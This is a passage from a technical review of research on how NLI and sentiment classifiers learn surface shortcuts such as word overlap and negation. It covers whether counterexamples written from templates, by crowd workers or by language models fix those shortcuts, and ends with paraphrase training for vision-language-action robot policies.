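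These results are the strongest evidence in this line of work that template counterexamples can teach models more than the template itself. They favour the missed connection hypothesis for most kinds of lexical overlap. But the benefit hardly extended to the other two shortcuts. Averaged over both labels, accuracy rose from 52% to 54% on subsequence cases and from 56% to 58% on constituent cases.

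On average, BERT did worse on the passives than before. Min and colleagues suggest that the representational inadequacy hypothesis may hold for passives, in which case BERT would need many more examples. This fits the near-perfect scores in McCoy and colleagues' first experiment, which supplied about 1,000 passives with each label. It is also possible that BERT learned the order of the nouns only for that one frame.

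### What the unsuccessful data had in common

Min and colleagues also tried several kinds of data that worked less well. In one control, they shuffled the words of both sentences and assigned a random label, to test whether BERT could learn to infer nothing from words without their order. This brought no reliable improvement. BERT therefore needed examples of grammatical sentences whose order mattered, not just exposure to odd word orders.

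The choice of premise also mattered. Pairing a swapped hypothesis with the original MultiNLI premise brought accuracy on the non-entailed overlap cases to only 44%, probably because the original premise often uses different words from the hypothesis. For example, "There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection" lacks the hypothesis's verb, "contain", so a model can reject the swapped hypothesis while still relying on the overlap shortcut.

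BERT trained on passive pairs, half of them entailed and half not, scored 31%, close to the 28% of unmodified BERT. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT may have learned to check word order only in sentences with a passive marker such as "by". Even on the passives in HANS, BERT trained on passives scored 1%, compared with 13% for BERT trained on swaps. The swaps have no such marker, so BERT could not limit what it learned to sentences with one.

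### Inoculation by fine-tuning

If a few hundred examples can repair a failure, the failure may say more about the training data than about the model. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned this idea into a diagnostic method. They train a model on an ordinary dataset, fine-tune it on a small number of examples from a challenge set, and then test it on both. They distinguish three outcomes:

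- The model improves on the challenge set and keeps its original score, which suggests that the original data lacked variety.
- Neither score changes, which suggests a weakness in the model.
- The original score falls, which suggests that the two datasets conflict, perhaps because one of them contains artifacts.

They applied the method to two NLI models that predate BERT. One challenge set adds "and true is true" to each hypothesis, and another adds "and false is not true", which introduces a negation without changing the label. With only 100 examples, one of the models recovered more than 90% of its lost accuracy on both sets. By their criteria, MultiNLI had a gap that was easy to fill. But the added phrase never changes, so a model can pass by learning to ignore it, which would not help with a negation in any other form.

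Their results on numerical reasoning illustrate the risk. The challenge set contains pairs such as "Tim has 350 pounds of cement" and "Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement". One model needed 100 examples to close the gap and the other needed 750, though both became less accurate on MultiNLI. Liu and colleagues doubted that a model could learn arithmetic so quickly. They found that three rules correctly label 82% of the set:

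1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction".
2. If the hypothesis contains either phrase, answer "neutral".
3. Otherwise, answer "entailment".

None of these rules uses the numbers. A similar problem affected a reading test that always put a distracting sentence at the end of the passage. Training on 400 examples recovered over 60% of the lost performance, and the researchers think the models exploited the sentence's fixed position.

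### New templates and new numbers

In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) argue that successful inoculation cannot show whether a model has learned a phenomenon or only the distribution of one dataset. They built data in which they could vary sentence structure, vocabulary and numbers separately. They wrote templates based on MultiNLI premises, and crowd workers filled the slots with different phrases.

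Their first topic was the *dative alternation*, the choice between "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". Before the extra training, BERT labelled nearly all the pairs as entailments, so it got almost every entailment right but only 2% of the contradictions. Fine-tuning on up to 4,000 examples raised its accuracy on contradictions to about 90%, even though the test used new templates. It also generalised well to new verbs. But it did worse on complex sentences after training on simple ones than after training on complex ones.

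The second topic was numerical reasoning. For example, if there are 3 apples on a table, then there are more than 2. The labels depend on how the numbers compare, so the three rules above would not work. After about 10,000 training examples, BERT also did well on held-out templates, but its MultiNLI score fell by up to 6.5 points. By Liu and colleagues' criteria, BERT could apparently learn the phenomenon, and its earlier errors were largely due to the original training data.

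Rozen and colleagues then trained BERT only on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on other ranges. They kept the templates the same, so only the numbers and the phrases in the slots were new. BERT did well on new examples with numbers from 30 to 49. On numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299, it was still below 70% after 20,000 training examples and seemed to have stopped improving.

They suspect that BERT mostly memorised which number in a pair was larger. A range of 20 numbers allows only 400 ordered pairs, so each pair could appear about 50 times in 20,000 examples. Memorising pairs can hardly explain the earlier success on held-out templates, because that data used numbers from 2 to 999, which allow nearly a million pairs. But its training and test numbers came from the same range, so the earlier test did not measure whether BERT could compare numbers outside that range.

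The experiment shows that a model can train on 20,000 correctly labelled examples without learning the rule behind the labels, even when it does well on new examples with familiar numbers. The narrow training range is partly responsible for this failure. A wider range might have worked better, so the experiment doesn't show that BERT could never learn to compare numbers.

### Differences between training runs

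Scores on HANS depend heavily on the random seed. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI. The table shows their scores on some of the HANS cases where the overlap shortcut fails.

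| Non-entailed cases | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lexical overlap | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 points |
| Swapped subject and object | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 points |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |

McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that training can end at many equally good points, and that chance determines which one a model reaches. A later study of the same 100 models, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), fits this account. It reports that the models that used syntax and those that relied on overlap occupy separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights.

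Min and colleagues' main result is far too large for this variation to explain. Their 15 runs with 1,215 swaps scored 45 points higher on average than the 100 ordinary runs. If the spread was similar in both groups, the standard error of that difference is about 3.3 points.

The results for withheld templates are less certain because McCoy and colleagues report no repeated runs for them, but they can be compared with the 100 ordinary runs. None of those runs scored below 99% on entailed passives, so the added data almost certainly caused the fall to 0%. Similarly, the scores of 97% on prepositional phrases and 84% on relative clauses exceed the best of the ordinary runs. When the template for sentences such as "The managers near the scientist shouted" was withheld, the score rose from 6% to 39%, but this apparent success is doubtful because one ordinary run had reached 35%.

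The problem persists in recent work on BERT. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a method that finds shortcuts automatically and trains the model to rely on them less. Accuracy on non-entailed overlap cases averaged 54% over three runs, compared with 10% after ordinary training, but with a spread of 19 points either way.

### How far the failures persist

Larger language models do much better on HANS. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), GPT-4o scored 82% without any training examples. BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI scored 52%, the crowd workers 76% and the linguists 97%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so stronger models would probably score higher.

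They also gave GPT-4o a graph of each sentence's meaning, showing who did what to whom. Its HANS score rose to 87%, but its MultiNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. They found that the graphs exaggerated small differences between the sentences and pushed the model towards "non-entailment". Half the answers on HANS are "entailment", so if that shift raised accuracy there, many of GPT-4o's earlier errors were probably still wrong "entailment" answers. The result also illustrates how a model can improve on HANS while getting worse at inference in general.

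Fine-tuning can still teach a larger model the overlap shortcut. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on MultiNLI and then on examples generated by another copy of the model. They expected the synthetic data to strengthen the shortcut, but it had no consistent effect. The link between overlap and entailment was only slightly stronger in the synthetic data, where about 92% of examples with complete overlap were entailments, compared with 90% in MultiNLI.

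They then selected synthetic examples so that every entailment had complete word overlap and no other example did. After Llama-2 was fine-tuned on this set, its accuracy on non-entailed overlap cases fell towards zero. It was pretrained on far more text than BERT, but it still adopted a shortcut that fit its fine-tuning data perfectly.

Newer models may also have seen the test items in pretraining. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) examined this for MultiNLI by altering the inputs and measuring how much accuracy language models retained. Three indicators of whether a model had seen the data were not associated with how well it withstood the changes. The alterations also biased models towards a single label, which can make raw accuracy understate what they retained. The study concludes that robustness to such changes alone cannot establish understanding or memorisation.

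## Counterexamples edited by people and by language models

Templates give researchers control, but a model can tie what it learns to the templates' few sentence frames. Edits to real examples keep more of the original text's variety. But editors have habits, and these can become cues as regular as those in templates.

### What crowd workers changed

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit film reviews and SNLI pairs. Workers had to edit each review so that the opposite label applied, keep the text coherent, and avoid unnecessary changes. They swapped adjectives, added sarcastic quotation marks, or changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". The training set contained 1,707 original reviews and one edited copy of each.

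Two workers edited each review, and on average both changed only about a quarter of the places that at least one of them changed. Most reviews therefore offer several ways to reverse the sentiment, and an edited copy uses only some of them.

For NLI, some workers edited the hypothesis and kept the premise, while others did the reverse. Each group wrote a version for each of the two other labels, so every original pair gained four edited versions. Other workers then checked the labels. This produced about 8,300 training pairs, including about 1,700 originals. An edit took roughly four minutes and cost $0.65, plus payments for checking.

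BERT trained on 3,400 original and edited film reviews scored 95.1% on edited reviews, compared with 86.1% after training on 3,400 ordinary reviews. Training with edits slightly lowered its accuracy on original reviews, from 90.2% to 88.5%. A simple word-based classifier improved from 54.3% to 87.3% on edited reviews. Such a classifier, when trained on ordinary reviews, treats "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. Workers had no reason to edit these words, so the words stopped predicting sentiment, as the linear theory implies.

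The same pool of crowd workers edited the training and test reviews under the same instructions, so a model could learn a new shortcut that works on both. BERT could tell edited reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A model could therefore keep its old associations for original reviews and reverse them for edited ones.

That rule would not help on unedited text from other sources. Kaushik and colleagues tested five kinds of models on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp data, and training with edits beat training on the same amount of ordinary data in 14 of 15 comparisons. BERT gained between 3.6 and 5.1 points. For sentiment, this is good evidence that the edits taught the models something more general than recognising edited reviews.

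The NLI results are less clear. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent. In each edited pair, either the premise or the hypothesis is edited, and the other is original.

| Training pairs | Original pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 ordinary | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 8,300 ordinary | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 1,700 ordinary and 6,600 edited | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
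| 500,000 ordinary | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

With 8,300 training pairs, the edits raised accuracy by 20 points on edited premises but only 3.5 points on edited hypotheses. Annotation artifacts probably explain much of the difference. When a worker edits only the premise, the label changes but the hypothesis keeps its wording, so a cue in the hypothesis points to the wrong label. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs scored 20.5% on edited premises, below the 34.6% from always picking the most common label.

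The same classifier scored 46.6% on edited hypotheses, so the new hypotheses must contain some of the old cues. For example, when workers turned an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction, "no" was among the ten words they inserted most often. Editing premises automatically works against hypothesis shortcuts, but people who edit hypotheses can write the same cues again.

### The same number of ordinary examples

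All the edited NLI test pairs came from the same procedure as the training edits, and Kaushik and colleagues tested only their sentiment models on outside data. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested NLI models on outside data in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the 8,300 augmented pairs, 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, or only the 1,700 originals, and tested each model on MultiNLI.

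Models trained on the augmented set did better on MultiNLI than those trained on the 1,700 originals, but no better than those trained on the 8,300 ordinary pairs. Without this matched control, the counterexamples would have seemed to improve generalisation. Since the ordinary pairs helped about as much, this result gives no reason to think that the edits taught a better rule.

In Kaushik and colleagues' own figures, adding the edits raised BERT's average accuracy on the two kinds of edited pair from 49.6% to 67.1%. The same control, adding an equal number of ordinary pairs, raised it to 55.4%, so more data alone could explain about a third of the 17.5-point gain. The other 11.7 points are a real benefit on these crowd workers' edits, but RoBERTa showed no corresponding benefit on MultiNLI.

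Minimal edits also add less new language than ordinary pairs do. The augmented set contains about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size and 21,500 in the originals. Huang and colleagues suggest that the augmented set's improvement over the originals may come from its greater variety, which ordinary pairs supply more efficiently.

Models trained on the augmented set did about as well as models trained on ordinary pairs on most of Huang and colleagues' diagnostic tests. But on the test that adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, models trained on the augmented set did worse than those trained on ordinary pairs. They also did worse than models trained on just the 1,700 originals, so adding 6,600 counterexamples had made the models less reliable on this test. Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had strengthened the link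 between negation and contradiction. They could not learn anything from HANS, because all their models scored below 3% on similar examples.

If edits are no better than new examples, they may still be worth using if they are cheaper. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, studied this with BoolQ's yes-or-no questions about passages. Crowd workers changed up to four words of a question to reverse its answer, and kept trying until a trained model was unsure of it. Suppose a new question costs 1 unit and an edit costs r. Then a group of c questions, one new and the rest edits of it, costs

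1 + (c − 1)r.

When an edit cost as much as a new question (r = 1), replacing new questions with edits made no difference on two of three test sets. When r was 0.6 or less, edits gave higher accuracy for the same budget. At r = 0.6, a group of one new question and three edits costs as much as 2.8 new questions, so the same budget buys 43% more questions. Khashabi and colleagues estimate that r is about 0.33, because they paid $0.20 per edited question and guess that a new one would cost $0.60. At that ratio, training with edits improved accuracy by about 10 points on contrast sets and 5 on questions from another dataset. Experts wrote the contrast sets, so the test edits came from different people than the crowdsourced training edits.

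The saving may not exist for other tasks. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that crowd workers take about as long to edit an example as to write a new one. If so, they see no obvious value in paying for crowdsourced NLI edits as training data.

### Training on one kind of edit

Joshi and He show in a linear model that editing some relevant features can make a classifier ignore the others. They tested this on Kaushik and colleagues' NLI data by sorting the edits into types. Phrase replacement was the most common type, with 2,760 examples, and negation was the rarest, with 200.

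They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on edits of every type. The baseline was trained on a similar number of ordinary SNLI pairs. The table shows mean accuracy over five runs, in percent.

| Training data | Word replaced | Insertion | Phrase replaced | Quantity | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
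| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertion | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Models trained on insertions scored 79.3% on new insertions but only 55.0% on negations, where the baseline scored 69.3%. The two negation scores varied by 4.1 and 2.1 points across runs, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 14 points. Models trained on single-word replacements did worse than the baseline on every other type of edit. Both sets of models had apparently learned to look for the kind of change they were trained on, at the expense of other evidence.

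In two cases, training on one type of edit helped with other types. Training on insertions helped with deletions, perhaps because a deletion is an insertion in reverse. Training on phrase replacements transferred better than training on the other types, and Joshi and He think this is because the category is broad enough to include many single-word changes.

Edits transferred better on BoolQ, where Joshi and He replaced 683 of 9,427 training examples with edits of one type. Training on single-word replacements raised accuracy on quantity edits from 61.0% to 70.8% and on insertions from 57.1% to 66.8%. Training on negations slightly lowered accuracy on word and phrase replacements. The specialisation in the NLI table is therefore not inevitable, and it may have been prevented on BoolQ partly because most of the training examples were still ordinary ones. All these test edits came from the same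 crowdsourcing projects as the training edits, so some of the transfer could also come from learning how those workers rewrote questions.

If narrow edits cause the problem, more varied ones should help. Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 NLI examples and added one type of edit at a time. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose as the variety increased, and training on all the types of edit together gave higher accuracy than training on ordinary pairs. Because the size of the training set was fixed, this is much better evidence that variety helps than a comparison in which the dataset also grows.

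The advantage disappeared at about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, more ordinary SNLI pairs kept improving the model, while more edited data helped little. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' result at 8,300 examples. Joshi and He conclude that additional edits mostly repeat the same kinds of change. On BoolQ, adding more edited data reduced performance on questions from another dataset.

The benefit also seems to depend on the pretrained model. On MultiNLI, BERT scored 60.2% after training with edits and 59.7% after training on ordinary pairs, which is well within the variation between runs. RoBERTa did clearly worse with edits, scoring 70.0% compared with 73.8% without them. Joshi and He suggest that RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, could already learn the relevant features from the ordinary pairs. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason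 to expect stronger models to gain more from such edits.

### How edits strengthened old shortcuts

Joshi and He also confirmed Huang and colleagues' suspicion about negation. Contradiction was already the most common label among SNLI pairs with "no", "not" or "n't" in the hypothesis, and adding the edits made it even more common. Models trained with edits scored 49.6% on the "and false is not true" test, compared with 57.5% for models trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. On MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, they scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3%. These MultiNLI pairs had no artificial phrase added, so the problem is not limited to one odd construction.

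Word overlap also became a stronger cue for entailment in the edited data. Among pairs in which more than 90% of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise, the share of entailments was higher than in the original data. An editor can easily cause this by copying words from the hypothesis into the premise to make it support the hypothesis. Models trained with and without the edits all scored below 10% on the HANS cases where high overlap does not mean entailment, so the test could not show whether the edits made models rely on overlap more.

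The negation problem also appears in *PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a later study that sought a better way to train on the same human edits. The table shows accuracy on negation in percent. "Ordinary data" means the same number of unedited pairs. The tests contain none of the crowd's edits.

| Model | Ordinary data | Edits, standard training | Edits, PairCFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 41.0 | 35.4 | 39.2 |
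| RoBERTa | 52.5 | 45.8 | 55.2 |
| Sentence-BERT | 45.2 | 35.1 | 37.3 |

With standard training, the edits lowered accuracy for all three models. A different group got these results with different training settings, but they aren't fully independent of the earlier results because all three teams used edits from the same crowdsourcing project. Other workers with other instructions might have used negation differently.

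Qiu and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training objective. Suppose an original has features (r, c) and its edited copy has (r′, c), where c is the part the editor left alone. A classifier can separate the two using only r, so standard training puts most of the weight there. PairCFR adds a *contrastive loss*, which compares the model's internal representations of whole examples. For an example i and another example p with the same label, the loss is

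−log [exp(s_ip / τ) / (exp(s_ip / τ) + Σ_n exp(s_in / τ))],

where s is the similarity of two representations, τ is a constant, and n runs over the examples in the batch that have other labels. Most of those examples differ from i in both r and c, so the model gains by using both. PairCFR also puts each original in the same training batch as its edited copies.

Putting original examples and their edited counterparts in the same batch, without the contrastive loss, raised RoBERTa's accuracy on negation from 45.8% to 54.4%, so the effect of the same data depended considerably on how the researchers grouped it. The same change barely helped BERT. PairCFR, which also uses the contrastive loss, brought RoBERTa back above its score with ordinary data, but did not do so for BERT.

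PairCFR did better on other tests. On one half of MultiNLI, RoBERTa scored 71.8% with PairCFR and 70.4% with either ordinary data or standard training on edits. Qiu and colleagues also trained T5, another pretrained language model, with one to four edits per original. Its average accuracy on outside tests rose from 58.6% to 64.5%, which they attribute to diversity, but the training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 examples. The 8,300 examples did better than 20,000 ordinary pairs, which averaged 61.2%, but most of that advantage came from one test, which adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis. On the other four tests, the scores differed by 1.5 points or less.

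### Edits written by language models

Language models can write many more edits than people can, and perhaps more varied ones. They may also repeat certain patterns, as GPT-4 did when it wrote "swimming in a pool" thousands of times. Testing a trained model on another editor's examples helps show whether it has improved generally or only learned one generator's patterns.

In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 to rewrite sentences in ways a user can choose, such as adding a negation or filling a blank. They note that people asked to reverse "It is great for kids" may write "not great" but overlook "great for no one". Polyjuice is not designed for a particular task, so crowd workers labelled its output. Depending on the task, 40% to 63% of the edits left the original label unchanged. This is close to the even split that Gardner and colleagues recommend to keep individual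 words from predicting the label.

For sentiment, Wu and colleagues compared training on 4,000 originals and 2,000 Polyjuice edits with training on 6,000 originals. The edits made almost no difference to accuracy on ordinary reviews, but raised it by 1.6 to 1.8 points on two Twitter datasets and by 1.8 and 3.2 points on two sets of film reviews edited by people. However, Polyjuice had learned partly from edits in those same two collections.

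Random machine edits were less useful for NLI. In a pilot study, they seemed no more effective than the same amount of ordinary data. Wu and colleagues then chose patterns that seemed important, such as prepositions, and had Polyjuice vary only those, for example by replacing "beneath him" with "next to him". These guided edits worked at least as well as crowd workers' edits. Some of the useful diversity therefore came from people deciding what to vary.

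*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) drops the requirement that edits be minimal. Its generator rewrites more of a text to change its sentiment, while keeping it similar to the original. The paper reports that these rewrites improve sentiment classification on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data, in some settings more than human edits do. The gains on unfamiliar data are more informative, since text from other sources should not share the generator's habits. Looser rewriting adds variety but gives less control, because more of the text changes along with the label.

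### Testing one editor's data on another's

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, provide the best comparison between human and machine editors. They blanked out one part of an SNLI premise at a time and had GPT-3 fill the gap so that the hypothesis would get a different label. They discarded edits with obvious artifacts, such as a negation word or excessive word overlap. A stronger NLI model then acted as a "teacher", and they kept edits that produced a large value of

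p(new label | new premise, hypothesis) − p(new label | old premise, hypothesis).

The resulting edits were much more varied than the crowd's by a standard measure of repeated wording (0.23 compared with 0.79, where lower means more varied). In a sample labelled by annotators, 83% of the machine edits had the intended label, the same share as for the human edits. GPT-3 was worse than people at writing contradictions and often produced neutral pairs instead. Chen and colleagues suggest that people did better partly because they used simple tricks such as negation, which are reliable but leave artifacts.

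The table shows results for RoBERTa models trained on 100,000 SNLI examples, with or without added edits. The scores are contrast consistency, the percentage of pairs for which a model gets both items right. WANLI is an NLI dataset that GPT-3 wrote and people labelled.

| Added training data | Human edits | GPT-3 edits of SNLI | GPT-3 edits of WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 51.1 | 39.3 |
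| About 8,300 human-edited and original pairs | 63.6 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| About 65,000 DISCO pairs | 64.1 | 60.3 | 47.7 |

DISCO raised consistency by 5.0 points on human edits and by 9.2 and 8.4 points on GPT-3's edits. The human-edited data raised it by 4.5 points on human edits and by 3.0 and 3.5 points on GPT-3's. Each source of data helped most on tests from the same kind of editor, which may reflect that editor's habits, but each also helped on the other's tests, which is evidence of a more general improvement. DISCO added about eight times as much data as the human edits did, but had almost no advantage on the test of human edits.

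A model trained only on 75,000 DISCO examples also outperformed one trained on all 549,000 SNLI pairs on eight of ten outside tests, none of which contain DISCO's edits. For example, it scored 79.2% versus 78.5% on a difficult part of MultiNLI, and 79.1% versus 64.5% on a set derived from reading questions. Huang and colleagues' objection about size does not apply here, because the SNLI dataset was seven times larger.

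However, the edits may be only partly responsible. Chen and colleagues started from SNLI pairs that are ambiguous for models, and these may be better training examples even without editing. The teacher's choice of edits may also have passed on knowledge from its training. A control with unedited ambiguous pairs, or with ordinary pairs selected by the same teacher, would help separate these effects.

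HANS was one of the two exceptions. Training on DISCO alone gave 70.7%, compared with 73.1% for all of SNLI and 89.4% for WANLI. Adding DISCO to WANLI lowered the score to 87.4%. DISCO's more varied edits do not seem to have taught the word-order distinctions that HANS tests, even though the filter removed edits with excessive overlap.

### Edits aimed at particular phrases

In a more recent study, an automatic search first decides which cues the edits should target. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, scored each two-word phrase w and label l in SNLI by

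log count(w, l) × log [P(l | w) / P(l)].

This score favours phrases that are both common and strongly predictive. The top phrase for contradiction was "nobody is", which appears 1,784 times with that label and never with another. A version of the score that uses the plain count ranks the uninformative "in the" first.

For each of 14,631 pairs containing a high-scoring phrase, GPT-5-mini edited the premise so that the unchanged hypothesis would get a different label. Two language models had to approve every edit. The phrase then appeared equally often with two labels. Because GPT-5-mini did not edit the hypothesis, it could not add artifacts there.

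Román Jaimes then fine-tuned ELECTRA-Small, a pretrained model that had already been trained on all of SNLI. Under *dynamic balanced sampling*, half of each round's training data is a fresh random sample of ordinary SNLI pairs.

| Training | Accuracy on SNLI | Accuracy on originals and edits | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Then originals and edits only | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
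| Then originals and edits, with ordinary pairs | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

The sampling method protected accuracy on ordinary data but did not improve consistency, which was 81.0% with or without it. Román Jaimes explains the drop to 84.1% as forgetting. The mix of labels could also have contributed, because no edit was given a neutral label, by design. Only a sixth of the originals and edits combined were therefore neutral, compared with a third of SNLI.

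The test edits came from the same generator, instructions and automatic judges as the training edits, and targeted the same kind of phrase. On the ladder of held-out tests, they are close to new words in a known template. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 0% on consistency because the hypothesis stays the same while the label changes, so the gain cannot come from the hypothesis alone.

But a model could still use a new shortcut. A hypothesis with "nobody is" always contradicts its original premise and never contradicts the edited one. A model that could recognise GPT-5-mini's editing could therefore label these pairs correctly by answering "contradiction" for originals and "entailment" for edits. More generally, it could reverse the label associated with a phrase whenever the premise looks edited. Such small edits may be hard to recognise. BERT barely distinguished human-edited NLI pairs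 from originals (69.7% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always choosing "edited"). Román Jaimes reports no such check for GPT-5-mini's edits.

If the same generator also wrote edits that keep the label, this rule would fail, because an edited premise would no longer mean a changed answer. Human-written edits would be a further test. Without either test, the rise from 63.5% to 81.0% shows that the model learned to handle this generator's edits, but not how much its inference improved in general.

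The labels may also differ from SNLI's. The automatic judges had to assume that anything a premise left out did not exist. Under that rule, a hypothesis that mentions an extra person contradicts the premise, but many SNLI annotators would probably have labeled it neutral. Fine-tuning may therefore have taught the model this stricter rule along with the intended feature.

### Checking for a shortcut before correcting it

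A phrase can predict a label in the data without the model relying on it. *UNMASK*, published in August 2026, describes an automatic method that uses edits to check this before any correction:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a small program that returns true or false for any text.
2. Statistical tests on two separate parts of the data keep the patterns that predict a label.
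3. A screening test looks at examples where the pattern is present but points to the wrong label, to see whether the classifier gives that label unusually often.
4. GPT-4o minimally edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label then falls reliably, the method counts the pattern as a shortcut that the classifier uses.

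These edits preserve the label, unlike those in counterfactually augmented data, and are not used for training. A different language model checks them. In a manual audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept their label.

The method found ten patterns in MultiNLI, including forms of word overlap and negation. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six, although they had the same training data. Neither used the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though it strongly predicted contradiction. Adding counterexamples for every cue in a dataset would therefore direct some effort at cues the model doesn't use.

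For sentiment, the statistical tests flagged predictive words in two datasets of film reviews. Thirteen of these patterns had enough examples to check, and BERT passed every check. This fits the researchers' explanation that sentiment words are part of what the task measures, but it is weak evidence that BERT judges sentiment properly. An edit that removes one positive word but keeps the review positive must leave or add other positive language, so a model that only counted positive words could pass too.

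To correct the confirmed shortcuts, the researchers used existing training examples instead of edited ones. The most successful method for NLI trains the classifier alongside a simple model that is given only the shortcut patterns, so that the classifier gains less from learning them. It also gives more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. The method raised accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% for BERT and from 74.5% to 78.6% for RoBERTa. HANS comes from separate templates, so familiarity with GPT-4o's editing cannot explain the gains. BERT's accuracy on SNLI hardly changed.

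It is less certain that the check itself improves the correction. The researchers tested this on online comments classified as toxic or not. On the group of comments it handled worst, BERT scored 71.8% with only the nine patterns that passed the strictest check and 70.7% with all ten. The first figure varied by 1.9 points over three runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

The check also depends on GPT-4o changing only the pattern. When an example contained several suspected patterns, GPT-4o usually removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each one. The method works only for patterns that a short program can detect, so it can miss shortcuts based on topic or style, which may include the traces that a language model leaves in its own edits.

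## Paraphrase data and unseen phrasings

A model trained on paraphrase data may learn to respond to what the paraphrases have in common, or it may only learn to recognise more wordings. It could even learn to give the same answer to every paraphrase by ignoring the text.

### Robot policies trained on reworded instructions

An experiment with simulated robots separates these explanations well. A *vision-language-action policy* is a model that turns a camera image and a written instruction into movements. LIBERO, a standard benchmark for such policies, has four suites of ten tasks. Developers fine-tune a policy on a suite's ten tasks, each with one fixed instruction, and then test it with the same instructions. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) reworded the instructions. On the LIBERO-Spatial suite, a policy called OpenVLA succeeded in 85.6% of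 runs with its training instructions but only 47.6% with paraphrases.

They first tried to recover the loss without retraining, by giving OpenVLA several paraphrases and choosing the action closest to all the others. Suppose the action for paraphrase k is a\* + b_k + ε_k, where a\* is a correct action, b_k is a systematic error caused by the wording, and ε_k is random noise. The average of K such actions has an expected squared error of

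‖(1/K) Σ b_k‖² + (1/K²) Σ E‖ε_k‖².

Averaging over paraphrases reduces noise, but it removes systematic errors only if they cancel out. With three paraphrases, OpenVLA succeeded in 53.2% of runs, which is not clearly better than with one. The unfamiliar wordings apparently share a bias, so the fix has to come from training.

Li and colleagues then trained OpenVLA for another 2,000 steps on its original demonstrations, replacing the instructions with 210 paraphrases, about 21 per task. A matched control had the same additional training with the original instructions. They also kept some paraphrases out of training, written in a different style with polite phrases and filler words at the start. The table shows the percentage of successful runs.

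| Policy | Original instruction | Paraphrases from the training pool | Withheld paraphrases | Another task's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 85.6 | 47.6 | 57.6 | 2.4 |
| Control | 82.8 | 50.8 | 56.4 | not reported |
| Trained on paraphrases | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 2.8 |

Training on paraphrases beat the control by 32.8 points on paraphrases from the training pool and by 27.2 points on withheld ones, so neither additional training nor memorised wordings can explain the gain. A second pair of training runs gave similar results. The withheld paraphrases were somewhat easier, since the untrained policy did better on them, so the comparison with the control is more informative than the raw scores.

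The gains were smaller for OpenVLA-OFT, a stronger version that lost only 10.4 points on paraphrases in another suite, LIBERO-Goal. There, training on paraphrases beat the control by 9.6 points on trained phrasings and 4.8 points on withheld ones. The control lost only 7.2 points on the withheld phrasings, so there was less to recover. The 4.8-point estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 8.8.

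The size of the drop also depended on the kind of rewording. Before the additional training, replacing words lowered OpenVLA's performance by 14.8 points, restructuring sentences by 48.0, and adding typing errors and odd capitalisation by 28.8. Training on paraphrases almost eliminated the first two losses and reduced the third to 6.8 points, although the training data contained no typing errors. This was the largest remaining loss, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

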